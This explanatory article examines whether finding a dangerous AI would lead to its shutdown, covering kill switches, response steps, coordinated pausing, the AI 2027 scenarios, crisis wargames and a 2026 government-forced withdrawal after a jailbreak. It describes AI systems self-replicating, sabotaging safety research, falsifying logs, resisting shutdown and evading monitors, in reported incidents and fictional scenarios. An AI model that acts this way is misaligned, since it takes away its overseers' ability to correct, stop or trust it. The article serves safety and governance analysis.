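# Whether discovering a dangerous AI would lead to its shutdown or the seizure of its hardware

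## The steps between finding a dangerous AI and stopping it

An AI system consists of a model, the software around it and the computers that run both. The model is a file of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run it. Much of the worry about AI safety is about what might happen if a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, turned out to be dangerous.

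People must do quite a few things between noticing a dangerous AI and stopping it. A common reply to worries about such an AI is that somebody would notice, and then the company would switch the system off or the authorities would seize the servers. This reply may be right for many dangers, but it skips those steps and is vague about what people have noticed. Switching off the system and seizing the servers are both interventions, meaning deliberate acts that stop or restrict a particular AI system, even if they only pause a single run.

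### What "discovered" can mean

Testers may discover that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computers unaided, or that a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block) gets it to help with a weapon. The model may not have harmed anyone yet, and the argument is about what it could do in the wrong hands. The usual remedy is withdrawal, in which the developer stops offering the model to users but keeps the model itself. Two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

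A company may instead catch its own system misbehaving (acting in ways its developers did not intend). In that case, the company usually still controls the machines and can end the run. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated the break-in. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions into outside companies since April. It calls the incidents warning shots (incidents that show a danger plainly without causing a catastrophe).

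People worry most about discovering a system that is already running outside its operators' control, perhaps on machines that nobody has identified. Such a system is called a rogue AI, whatever the cause. The broader term is loss of control, which means that human oversight no longer constrains what an AI system does, but experts differ on exactly what counts. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes any potentially catastrophic failure of oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must also be extremely costly or impossible. If an agent ignored its limits for an afternoon but stopped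 when an engineer ended the process, the incident could count under RAND's definition but not under the stricter one.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether discovery leads to shutdown simply because one pictures that engineer and the other pictures copies on machines nobody has found.

### Eight steps, and who takes them

Gruetzemacher lists the stages of a response as detection, verification, containment, neutralisation, and recovery, which is close to the standard cycle for handling cyberattacks. This list suits a team that already has permission to act. Whether anyone would act at all depends on human and legal steps, which need their own stages.

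| Step | What has to happen | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices a sign that a system is dangerous, misbehaving or out of control | Developer's monitoring staff, outside evaluators, victims |
| Attribution | Investigators work out which system caused the sign, who runs it and on which machines | Developer, cloud provider, security firms, police |
| Agreement | The people with a say settle what the evidence means | Safety staff and managers, government experts |
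| Decision | Someone chooses to act, and chooses how | Company executive, minister or agency head |
| Legal authority | The decider has, or gets, the right to act | Company on its own machines; otherwise a regulator or court |
| Execution | Whoever holds the switch uses it | Developer, cloprovider, data-centre operator, network carrier, utility |
| Check | Someone confirms that the system has stopped everywhere | Developer, outside evaluators, investigators |
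| Keeping the measure in force | The restriction lasts until someone has removed the danger | The decider, under pressure from users and customers |

Detection falls mostly to developers. Somani and colleagues point out that it relies on pre-release tests and the developers' own monitoring, with limited outside validation, and that models may behave differently when tested. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a generic frontier developer from public documents and included a 30-minute monitoring lag. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing agents' sessions after the sessions end.

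Attribution can be quick when a company is reading its own logs, but it could be the hardest step for an escaped system. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. As Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, the sites that could host a model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

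Then people have to agree on what the evidence shows. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the US government and Anthropic interpreted the same evidence differently in June 2026. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes setting some in advance, so that measurable capabilities, such as an AI copying itself without help, would each trigger a set response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* adds that escalation has to come early enough for other countries to help with containment. Thresholds set in advance would let people have much of the argument before an emergency, though they would still have to agree that a system had crossed one.

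Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks provide for pausing or restricting a model but don't name who has the authority to do it. The frameworks do name who may widen a model's deployment, but not who may narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that developers may well have such people without saying so publicly. Developers may also be reluctant to shut a model down. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, who thinks the incentives work against using a switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and harms competitiveness.

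A company can generally end a run on its own servers without a court order, but for anyone else the legal step can be the longest. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would cover and when it would be justified. Carrying out the order then depends on reaching whoever can shut the system down. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them. The difficulty is real, but this is an advocate's estimate and isn't based on a measured case.

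The last two steps are easy to forget because the system appears to be off. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports researchers' point that shutting down one machine achieves little if working copies exist elsewhere. Gruetzemacher considers a system that has hidden dormant copies of itself and starts again when the restrictions ease. Lifting containment before removing the threat brings back roughly the original danger. Yet the quieter the system is, the more tempted people are to restore what they switched off, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would keep the measures in place indefinitely unless the damage had been close to existential.

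### Switches from narrow to broad

A kill switch is a prepared technical means of stopping an AI system quickly, or a legal power to order this. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, but AI has no single equivalent. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the possible interventions by level, from chips and buildings to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or firms with technical control of the switch, who need not have developed the technology or even own it.

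Both targeted and broad actions are possible at every level. On the network, an operator can block one address or cut the links among many. At the physical level, someone can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one of the narrowest switches, a product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. Withdrawing a model affects every user at once, but the developer's own staff can still run it. Quarantining the weights prevents this by locking the file away, so that nobody can run the model until someone has cleared it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a signal that data-centre chips would have to receive every minute to keep working. The authorities could then stop the chips by withholding the signal.

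Measures to stop an AI become much more damaging once they extend beyond a single facility. Gruetzemacher puts measures that affect at most one facility in the lowest class, disruption of networks and cloud regions in the next, and the shutdown of power and production, which would likely harm billions of people, in the highest. Intermediate cases may be rare, since an incident that spreads beyond one data centre will probably reach more than two or three. Colgan and colleagues describe a similar escalation in six steps, from the developer's own monitoring to disconnection from the electricity grid.

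A narrow measure, such as cutting off one account or chip, requires knowing which one to target. When attribution is too poor for that, a broader measure can still work, but it does more collateral damage, which makes agreement and legal authority harder to get. Feldgoise and colleagues compare a criminal using a commercial model, whom a provider might stop by restricting access, with an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge. Stopping the agent may take several broader switches and more coordination among their owners.

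They also list questions that anyone issuing a shutdown order may have to answer: where the incident originates, which mechanism or combination of mechanisms will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how anyone will evaluate and verify the result. These are good questions for an official who has already decided to act and may lawfully do so, but they skip about half the steps between discovery and shutdown. Vermeer considers a local cutoff technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible.

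### Illustration: five steps at 80%

Suppose that stopping a system takes five steps (detecting, attributing, agreeing, deciding and executing), and that each has an 80% chance of success regardless of how the others turn out. These figures are invented. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a shutdown can be unlikely even when each step is likely to succeed. For a 90% chance overall, each step would need about a 98% chance of success.

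The weak part of this estimate is the assumption that the steps are independent. Strong evidence makes a dangerous system easier to trace, to agree about and to act against. If half of all incidents are blatant, with each step succeeding 98% of the time, and the other half are murky, with each step succeeding 62% of the time, the average for each step is still 80%. But the whole chain now succeeds in about half of all incidents instead of a third, because it succeeds in 90% of the blatant ones and only 9% of the murky ones.

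On average, this makes shutdown more likely than simply multiplying the odds of each step would suggest. But incidents involving a deceptive system are likely to fall in the murky half, because such a system can lower the odds at every step by hiding its activity, falsifying the logs, or persuading the people who would give the order. Colgan and colleagues describe shutdown measures failing together as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than a run of bad luck. Safeguards can also weaken together without deception. Carlucci and colleagues describe how permissions, alert thresholds and review rules can all loosen over months under the same pressure to get work done.

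Backup switches have the same problem. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing and each sufficient on its own. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. Similarly, having both a developer's switch and a data centre's switch adds much less protection if both rely on the same falsified logs.

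Nobody can yet replace the invented percentages with measured ones. Carlucci and colleagues decided against this kind of calculation for loss of control because there is no established way to break the path into steps and there are no catastrophic cases to count. Multiplying the percentages also assumes that a failed step is final, but managers who refuse on Monday may agree on Wednesday, and the outcome then depends on whether that is soon enough.

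### Illustration: adding up the delays

An intervention comes in time only if the steps up to execution together take less time than the system needs to do its harm or copy itself elsewhere. Both times are counted from when the system starts, which may be well before anyone notices. In the table below, the half hour for detection is the monitoring lag from Carlucci and colleagues, and the other delays are invented.

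| Step | Developer stops a system on its own servers | Government orders another firm to stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Attribution | 15 minutes | 6 hours |
| Agreement | 45 minutes | 12 hours |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Legal authority | none needed | 24 hours |
| Execution | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Total | 2 hours 5 minutes | 49 hours 30 minutes |

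The one measured figure for how fast an AI can copy itself comes from a May 2026 test in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), in which a model copied itself across three further machines in 2 hours 41 minutes. At that average pace of about 54 minutes per copy, the developer in the table would shut down the original after the second copy was made but before the third. The government would arrive about 47 hours after the third.

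This test shows the fast end of what could happen, because the target machines had no layers of defence. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, thinks the result might look far less scary on a company network with even moderate monitoring. The model was also small. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that today's large models are big enough that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. If a dangerous capability is found before release, the model may not be copying itself, and two days of argument may do little harm.

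Some of these steps can be completed in advance. A company can name the person who decides, and a legislature can grant the authority. For accidents among fast-moving AI systems, Gruetzemacher also proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor, so that no time is spent reaching agreement or making a decision during the emergency. But circuit breakers can trip by mistake. Pausing one company's agents in error would be a nuisance, while cutting power to a region could kill people. For shutdowns on that scale, Gruetzemacher mostly wants humans to decide at the highest political level.

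## The argument that discovery brings shutdown, its critics, and exercises that tested it

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May, the mathematician Alan Turing mainly argued that it was reasonable to call digital computers brains. He also asked what position people would be in if machines came to think better than they do. Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at well-chosen times, he thought they would feel humbled as a species. This was an aside about human pride, and Turing did not discuss who would cut the power or how that person would know when to do it.

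In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, would behave well while it was weak because it would expect people to stop it if they discovered its real goals. It would act on those goals only once people could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

His argument depends on the AI expecting people to act on a discovery, whether or not they really would. But the AI would presumably base this expectation on how people behave. If companies habitually carried on after alarming discoveries, a misaligned AI would have less reason to hide and more reason to risk being caught. Discoveries would therefore probably be more common if they didn't lead to shutdown.

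Discovery leads to shutdown only if the people who control the machines see the evidence while they still control them, believe it, and would rather lose the model than run the risk. People who expect a shutdown tend to think the last two conditions are easy to meet.

### Why one might expect a shutdown

Withdrawing a single model looks cheap compared with a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that withdrawal would cost $2 billion and that the catastrophe the model might cause would do $10 trillion of damage. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if it removes a risk of catastrophe greater than 1 in 5,000, or 0.02% (2 billion divided by 10 trillion). Few people who had caught a model trying to escape would put the risk lower than that.

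*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that companies building advanced AI should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. These experts could still disagree about whether to pause for any particular model, because they may differ on what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

A visible incident might settle some of those disagreements. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post, describes how its writer had followed the arguments for years but still felt sceptical deep down until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The post is weak evidence that a clear threat unites people, since the writer was already involved in AI safety and an executive or a minister may be harder to convince.

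Fear of lawsuits should push companies the same way. A company that finds a danger and carries on will usually have left memos showing that it knew, which makes a later claim for damages easier to win. This threat works best for ordinary accidents, which leave injured people to sue and a solvent company to pay them. It works less well for a model used only inside the company, where no customer has been harmed yet, and hardly works for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

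### Why a company might keep the model running

The calculation above counts the whole world's losses. A company that counts only its own can't lose more than it is worth, say $200 billion, so the same $2 billion withdrawal pays off only if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%. If a rival is about to release a similar model anyway, withdrawing one model removes only part of the danger. If that part is a tenth, a purely selfish company would withdraw its model only when it put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

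At that point, a safety researcher who puts the chance at 30% and a chief executive who puts it at 3% will disagree about what to do. Both figures are far above one in 500, the level at which society would want the model stopped even after allowing for the rival. Even a chief executive who is neither reckless nor dishonest would keep the model running if they somewhat doubted the evidence and counted only the company's losses.

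Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the book's website, they write that users can't shut down the most powerful models by turning off their phones, because the models run in corporate data centres, and that it is hard to get companies to turn off something that earns money. They add that companies have repeatedly observed models planning to steal their own weights and have dismissed each incident, either because the model was too incompetent to succeed or because, in the companies' view, it behaved that way only because the test was contrived.

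People who call such behaviour an artefact of the test may sometimes be right. Testers often have to build an artificial situation to find out what a model would do, and a model that behaves badly there may never do so in ordinary use. But the same objection can be made to any test, because no test exactly reproduces ordinary use. If nobody has said beforehand which result would count, somebody can always ask for another experiment, and the model stays in use while the experiment runs.

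Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that, as long as companies respond like this, a model will escape as soon as it becomes more capable than they are prepared for. Past test results alone seem too weak to support that conclusion. A company may dismiss a plan in a contrived test and still react quickly to a real break-in. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is better evidence of how companies react to real break-ins.

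The rest of their reply is that even a company eager to act might not find out in time. A smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape, it could have code running elsewhere on the internet, have taken refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or have worked out how to run smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. Bostrom has much the same worry, and how much weight it deserves depends on how capable the first badly misaligned system is. A less capable one would probably give itself away early, when it is still easy to stop.

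### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked a visitor whether people could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. The visitor wrote up the answer as *Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum post about what it calls "un-unpluggability". It deliberately sets aside whether an AI would want to resist, and lists six properties that can make any system hard to switch off:

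- Rapidity: the system becomes powerful faster than anyone can react, even if they have access to the switch.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice how powerful the system has become, or know that it is powerful and fail to see that its effects will be harmful.
- Robustness: the system has no single point of failure, so somebody has to find and disable many parts.
- Dependence: other valuable things have come to rely on the system, and turning it off would damage them.
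- Defence: the system, or someone on its behalf, can fight back with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection.
- Expansionism: the system copies itself or grows, which makes it both more robust and quicker to spread.

A system doesn't need all six, and enough of any one may suffice. Some can also compensate for a lack of others. A quick response can make up for poor warning, and early warning leaves time for slow reactions, as it would with an approaching meteorite.

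Several of these properties can arise without a misaligned AI. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and they plan for the possibility that someone will cut the power to some of the machines. Competing developers have good commercial reasons to make their systems fast and to get customers to rely on them. But according to the post, imperceptibility, defence and expansionism will probably arise mostly later, in AI systems that understand their own situation, unless people produce them by mistake or out of malice.

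Dependence is the property that matters most for the argument about discovery, because people who would be harmed by a shutdown have a reason to resist it even after they know about the danger. The post therefore asks who the "we" is in "can't we just unplug it?" It predicts that the earliest pressure against unplugging AI may come as much from emotional attachment and concern for the AI's own welfare as from economic need.

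OpenAI faced a mild version of this in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a complaint that got 10,000 upvotes on Reddit, from a user who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. The chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within days to bring the model back. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported its return on 13 August, six days after the launch of GPT-5. According to Fortune (2026), users protested again when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in early 2026. A podcast host interviewing Altman live said thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat.

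OpenAI was replacing an old product, and nobody had declared GPT-4o too dangerous to run, so it was easy for the company to give way. A company with a serious safety reason could have held out for longer. On the other hand, these users had lost a chatbot and already had a newer one. A hospital or bank that relied on a model for its daily work would lose much more if the model were suddenly shut down, and would have better lawyers to contest the decision.

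### Pausing together

A company can prepare its customers for a shutdown, but it can do little about its rivals on its own. To address this problem, Alaga and Schuett, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, propose in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and tells the other developers, directly or through a third party. All developers then pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already released and hold back related research. The developer of the failed model contains it and studies what went wrong. Work resumes only after the models reach agreed safety thresholds.

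In the calculation above, this would raise the share of the danger that a withdrawal removes. If every serious rival paused too, that share might rise from a tenth to nearly all, and the selfish company's threshold would fall from 10% back towards 1%. If only some rivals paused, both changes would be smaller.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes the others stop.

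| Version | How other developers learn of a failed test | What makes them pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published results | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor tells them | Agreements with the auditor | The auditor |
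| Legal requirement | A regulator tells them | The regulator's powers, including fines | The regulator |

They think the law should eventually require pauses. Until then, they favour the mutual auditor as a reasonable compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. In 2023 they thought only one organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), could serve as that auditor.

They worry most about competition law. American and European rules both restrict agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and an agreement to stop releasing products could count as one. An American court might not accept public benefit as a defence. Companies might avoid the problem by making separate commitments without discussing them, or by letting the auditor pass on the news. But even a lawful contract can be hard to enforce, since a developer might decide to pay the penalty and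 carry on. Developers might also abuse the scheme. A company that was behind could welcome a pause to catch up, and one that was ahead could trigger a pause to delay everyone else.

Some people will object that an American pause would let China catch up. Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overblown. They expected pauses to be short and American export controls to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. They also expected fear of the Communist Party to make those companies wary of building frontier language models. This last expectation has held up poorly, since Chinese companies now compete close to the frontier.

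No group of frontier developers appears to have adopted the scheme. More recent proposals rely on governments instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay that calls for a deal between all major world powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, under which superintelligence would take many years to develop, maybe a decade, instead of a single year. Competition law would probably be less of an obstacle to such a deal, but each government would need a way to check the other's data centres, and they have no auditor that both already trust.

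### A committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, illustrates much of this argument with a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company's best model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and is misaligned. It is caught in September 2027, when an older model, Agent-3, finds that some copies of Agent-4 do better at safety research when "noise" is added to them, almost as if Agent-4 had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover at odd moments. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, but together they look suspicious.

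The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. A month earlier, the company and the government had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where something suspicious turned up. Now that something has, a series of tense meetings follows.

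Then a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds to the outcry by setting up a joint oversight committee with the company. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive feigns neutrality and suggests a compromise: Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

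From here the scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs without making the model safe. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to it, and by 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other ending, two members vote differently, so the committee decides 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives.

The committee votes to slow down but doesn't shut Agent-4 down at once. The company first locks the shared memory that the model's copies use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They put the same questions to isolated copies, which contradict each other because they can no longer agree on a story. This gives the leadership enough evidence to shut the model down. According to a note in the scenario, most people would have needed far less evidence.

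After the shutdown, OpenBrain's safer replacement speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the company loses its lead over DeepCent. To win it back, the president effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This is about as close as the ending comes to a seizure of hardware, and it affects the competitors of OpenBrain, which built the dangerous model.

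AI 2027 considers it very plausible that people would never catch a model like Agent-4. It also suggests that such a model might risk an escape partly because the consequences of getting caught might be mild in a race. The writers could have tipped the committee's vote either way, so the two endings mostly show that they found both believable. The scenario is more useful for showing what they thought people would argue about when deciding whether to stop a model. Everyone on the committee accepts that a misaligned superhuman AI would be terrible, but they disagree about whether they have one and what China would do in the meantime.

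*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up from early 2026, changes two of the assumptions by giving OpenBrain strong American competitors and having Agent-4 resist shutdown. Another company, NeuroMorph, faces an easy decision when its model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software and four patients die. The logs show that the model had identified the risk, and NeuroMorph takes it off the market immediately.

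Agent-4 is a harder case because it has not publicly harmed anyone. In the story, the government has Agent-4 and a competitor's model test each other, but Agent-4 tampers with its logs beforehand and casts suspicion on the other model, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president still orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy, judging that the model is more likely than not misaligned. The government therefore acts on quite a low standard of evidence, despite the race with China.

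The order comes too late because Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's security, had let Chinese hackers steal its weights some weeks earlier. Many Chinese experts, advised by their own misaligned model, come to suspect that Washington stopped Agent-4 only because it would not serve American ambitions. DeepCent freezes its copies anyway but keeps the weights, and Agent-4 sends itself to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers before the freeze is complete. The people in this scenario agree, decide and give the order, but they fail at the last step, verifying that the system has stopped everywhere.

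### Games with people in them

The AI Futures Project also runs its written scenario, *AI 2027*, as a game in which players, rather than writers, decide what everyone does. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen people, who played roles such as the US president, the president's chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

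The share of games that end in a shutdown can't be treated as the probability of a real shutdown. A human has to invent the plans of a supposedly superhuman AI, and Adler admits that his were probably worse than a real AI's would be, which makes the AI too easy to beat. The game may also make the AI too hard to beat, because a facilitator can give a hidden AI abilities that it might not have. And players who switch off a model don't lose salary or share options, or face angry customers the next day. Games are more useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to plan for.

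In one exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, the players shut AI down too slowly. They included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that they had about as clear a warning as anyone could hope for, and they responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. The shutdown had also turned off any AI that might have been able to compete with it.

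This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that resolve is enough, though it is still a game. The players judged that the AI would probably win, but they didn't act out its victory. Their judgement also depends on whether a very smart AI could run on a few scattered computers. Hintze argues that today's large models are too big to spread unnoticed, which makes this less likely, at least until smaller models become as capable.

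Two other sessions ended in opposite ways. In one, the organisers assumed an American government much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected in reality. That government led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, and everyone else behaved roughly as expected. China had too little computing power and influence to secure a pause, and the AI won easily, even though missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. American companies' safety tests had missed the danger because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The two results follow fairly directly from which government the organisers made worried.

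The lead facilitators of *Intelligence Rising*, an older game about the AI race, have described what they learned from nearly four years of play. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that technology firms in the game tend to race, and that they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to keep the leader from deploying a transformative AI. Such action could also stop a system, but the motive is fear of losing the race, and a government could act without anyone having found a fault in the model.

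### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND runs shorter exercises for people closer to government. Its "Day After" sessions last two hours and put 10 to 16 participants in a simulated meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. According to Rich Girven, RAND held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

The scenario most relevant to shutdown is "Robot Insurgency", which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes after four sessions with different participants. At the start, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems.

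While the culprit was unknown, the participants couldn't settle on a response. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both at once. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. In this scenario, whether the US government would treat China as an enemy or an ally, and which machines it would switch off, depended on who or what was responsible.

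In all four sessions, the participants wanted to attack the culprit without hesitation once they learned it was an AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. This supports the view that a clear and lethal threat brings people together. But the participants lacked the means to respond. They thought the government was poor at shutting down vehicles, robots and similar systems, didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first and had no ready plan for finding the compromised machines. Many said an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. Some wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

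These sessions may not be a reliable guide to what the US government would do. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 participants across the four groups were current or former officials, and the other 33 were analysts. The scenario also told participants in the second half that an AI was responsible, so they did not have to decide whether to believe it. That is the hardest question, and the committee in *AI 2027* argues about little else. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to find out which information, capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis, and the gaps that came up in all four sessions are good evidence for that purpose.

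European officials faced a less dramatic and perhaps more likely problem. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on sessions they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The developer controlled the model, so nobody had to hunt for it. But the government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and opposing a national asset.

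The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to share. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance and independent experts who could evaluate a model.

In the second half of the exercise, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download. The officials had been debating how to handle FlowGPT's developer, but they now lost their leverage because criminals could run the new model on their own machines, whatever either company agreed to do.

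## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government faced a problem much like the one in the FlowGPT exercise. It learned that researchers had bypassed the safeguards of a model already on sale, but the developer, the American company Anthropic, didn't think the finding was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. Within about a day, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw that model and a closely related one.

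### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards to block dangerous uses of those abilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

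American and British government testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the US government had then approved the launch.

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to warn them about a jailbreak that its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from any disruption. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

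Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both under export controls. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

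Anthropic refused a request in the afternoon but obeyed an order that evening, and neither side has described any new evidence in between. The letter had legal force, and Reuters reports that it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

The withdrawal came less than five hours after the letter and roughly a day after Amazon's call. The hypothetical timetable given earlier allowed a government 49 and a half hours, including 12 to reach agreement. In this case, the government saved time by acting without agreement on what the evidence meant.

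Bloomberg (2026) reported that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not lawful permanent residents. The letter did not order a shutdown, and American users could have kept their access. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

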